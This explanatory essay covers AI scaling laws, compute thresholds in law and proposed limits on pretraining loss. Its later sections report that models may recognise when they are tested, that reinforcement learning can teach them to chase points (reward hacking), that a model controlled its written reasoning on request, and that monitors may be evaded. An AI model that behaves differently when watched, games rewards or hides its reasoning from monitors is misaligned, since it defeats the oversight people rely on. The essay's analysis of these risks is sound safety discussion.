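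Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to rule out extreme answers, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms of it. But the bounds, 10^24 and 10^41, are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the date depends largely on how the range between them is weighted.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AI progress by counting orders of magnitude, without reference to the brain. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better methods had been adding about as much again. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting models reason at length and use tools. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size by the end of 2027 could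 plausibly produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job.

| | Aschenbrenner in 2024 | Record by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest training runs | Half an order of magnitude a year | About 0.6 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 |
| Better methods | Half an order of magnitude a year | Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold a year is 0.45 |
| Long reasoning and tools | A large extra gain | o1 three months later, then faster growth in capability |
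| AI that can do a researcher's job | Plausible by the end of 2027 | Week-long checkable tasks, with weak judgement on open-ended ones |

His forecast has held up better than Cotra's so far, and its deadline is still a year away. Its weak point is the comparison with schoolchildren. Scaling laws don't provide a way to convert orders of magnitude into levels on that scale, and a model can be better than a professor at mathematics but fail at work that an office assistant does every day.

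### From universities to companies

If progress depends on large training runs, most of it will come from the institutions that can pay for them. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) measured the shift from universities to industry. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. The share of new American AI doctorates who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. In 2021, American government agencies other than the defence department spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* shows that universities' share of the largest experiments fell from about 60% in 2010 to almost nothing.

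The scaling laws can't have started this decline, because most of it came before 2020. But they gave companies a reason to continue, and they made small experiments more useful to companies than to universities. A laboratory that can afford the final training run can use a hundred small runs to learn how to configure it. A university group can do the same small runs but can't afford the large one needed to check whether the trend holds.

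Companies also stopped publishing what they had learned. The GPT-3 paper lists every model's size, training data and compute. Three years later, OpenAI left the size, architecture, data, hardware and compute out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing competition and safety. Scaling laws make such details more valuable to a rival, who can use a model's size and number of training tokens to work out the developer's training recipe.

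The loss records of late 2026 slightly reversed this. Pachocki wrote that the decision to publish OpenAI's record had taken some thought, since it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. Neither company published the compute behind its curve, so outsiders still can't fit a scaling law to either one.

### Are scaling laws self-fulfilling?

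Moore's law came true partly because people planned for it. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what chipmakers and their suppliers would need in each future year, and companies invested so as not to fall behind. Scaling laws could hold partly for the same reason. Investors pay for larger training runs because the scaling curve predicts a lower loss, engineers treat a loss above the curve as a fault to repair, and researchers abandon methods that have no scaling curve.

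Scaling laws are clearly self-fulfilling to some extent. In 2017, a Baidu team searched hardest for better training settings where its results missed the trend line. Anthropic's pitch to investors presented ever larger training runs as necessary to stay in business. Most of the growth in training compute since 2020 has also come from larger budgets rather than cheaper chips.

However, a scaling law, unlike Moore's law, is not a trend over time. Belief in scaling can raise the amount of compute, but it can't make a network predict better than its parameters and data allow. Developers shared a faith in the 2020 advice on model size, but Chinchilla showed that the advice was wrong. The loss of OpenAI's models also barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, even though confidence in scale was high.

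Belief in scaling may have distorted researchers' choice of questions. Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that faith in scale brought companies a windfall of capital, marginalized universities and discouraged publication, although the relationship between compute and performance was uncertain and changing quickly. She points to small recent models that outperform much larger old ones. Defenders of scaling can reply that newer methods and longer training explain those cases, and that the larger of two models from the same family and year is usually better. This answers the claim that size has stopped mattering, but not her complaint that alternatives were lost. The evidence on that complaint is thin on both sides because nobody has spent comparable sums on another approach.

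Diaz and Madaio make a different criticism in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023). A scaling law needs a single measure of performance. As a dataset grows, it includes text from more communities, whose members may disagree about what a good answer is. A model's average score can then rise while its answers get worse for some communities. Suppose a score rises from 70% to 80% for nine-tenths of users and falls from 70% to 50% for the rest. The average still rises to 77%, which the scaling curve would show as an improvement.

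Researchers could respond by fitting a separate curve for each group of people. Kaplan and colleagues did this for books, Wikipedia and web text, and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate for each. But they used the same measure for every kind of text, whereas groups of people can have conflicting standards. Diaz and Madaio's argument is mostly conceptual. They identify a way the laws could mislead but don't measure how often it happens.

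### Compute thresholds

Legislators adopted compute as a measure because they needed to identify powerful models before anyone had tested them, and a developer knows roughly how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

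The rule C ≈ 6ND converts these thresholds into model and dataset sizes. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP trains a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and a run of 10^26 FLOP trains one with about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The largest Llama 3 model, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, falls between the European and American thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, a developer in 2026 needs only about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match the loss that took 10^25 in 2023, and can build a far stronger model without crossing the threshold. Reasoning models add to the problem. Caputo warned in early 2025 that most laws on frontier AI assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced systems.

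McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, 机器之心 reports. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards a model's total, so a model could stay under the law's threshold in pretraining and cross it afterwards.

Kaplan's view of compute changed over the same years. In *Human Level AI by 2030?*, slides for a talk he had been revising since 2019, he wrote that increasing resources drove most of AI's progress and that scale was replacing complex algorithms. By December 2026 he considered a model's loss a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute.

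### Limits on loss

Pachocki's post of November 2026 proposed limiting how far developers lower a model's loss. He argued that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better compression of text, regardless of how much of the research AI systems have automated. OpenAI's unreleased model had a log-perplexity of 0.732, and he expected further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. Under the proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

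Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expected such methods to work less well as models improved, and he expected models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

The first limit would soon matter, because at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for most of 2026, the internal model's successors would enter Pachocki's window in two and a half to four months. At the pre-2026 rate, that would have taken from a year and a half to more than two years.

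Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss covers better methods as well as larger runs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Zvi, thought it much better for that reason. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for. Measuring loss per character would correct for it, but companies would also have to agree on a text that none of them trains on.

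In December, Kaplan raised three objections to a proposal to slow AI development by limiting models' loss, according to a summary by 机器之心. The first was that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. A strict limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Ivanov reached a related conclusion from open models, estimating that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Halving it would still be a large effect.

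Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. Under Goodhart's law, measures tend to become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate them. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test text. None of this would necessarily harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. But a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score on a broad capability index, and auditors could catch the lie. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

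Kaplan also argued that the limit could make AI less safe. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put small pretrained models through more intense reinforcement learning. In that training, he said, any flaw in how a task awards points teaches the model to pursue the points. Anthropic runs thousands of such training tasks. He cited as evidence the misaligned behaviour scores (lower is better) from automated audits of four models that had gone through the later stages of training together.

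| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These scores weakly support the objection. They suggest that stronger pretrained models behave better in audits, but the comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what the limit would change. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of that. A better test would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning and audit them all.

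Some evidence supports OpenAI's side as well. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan accepts all this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

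He proposed keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still oversee. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. A company would also wait a number of days before using a new frontier model in its own research on AI capabilities. This rule addresses a gap that Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Under a limit on finished models, a company can keep accumulating better methods, and the company or anyone who steals them could use them all at once when the limit ends. Stein-Perlman preferred limits on total compute, with delays in deployment as the next best choice.

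Kaplan, like Pachocki, wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and neither company has waited for an agreed measure before acting. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft.
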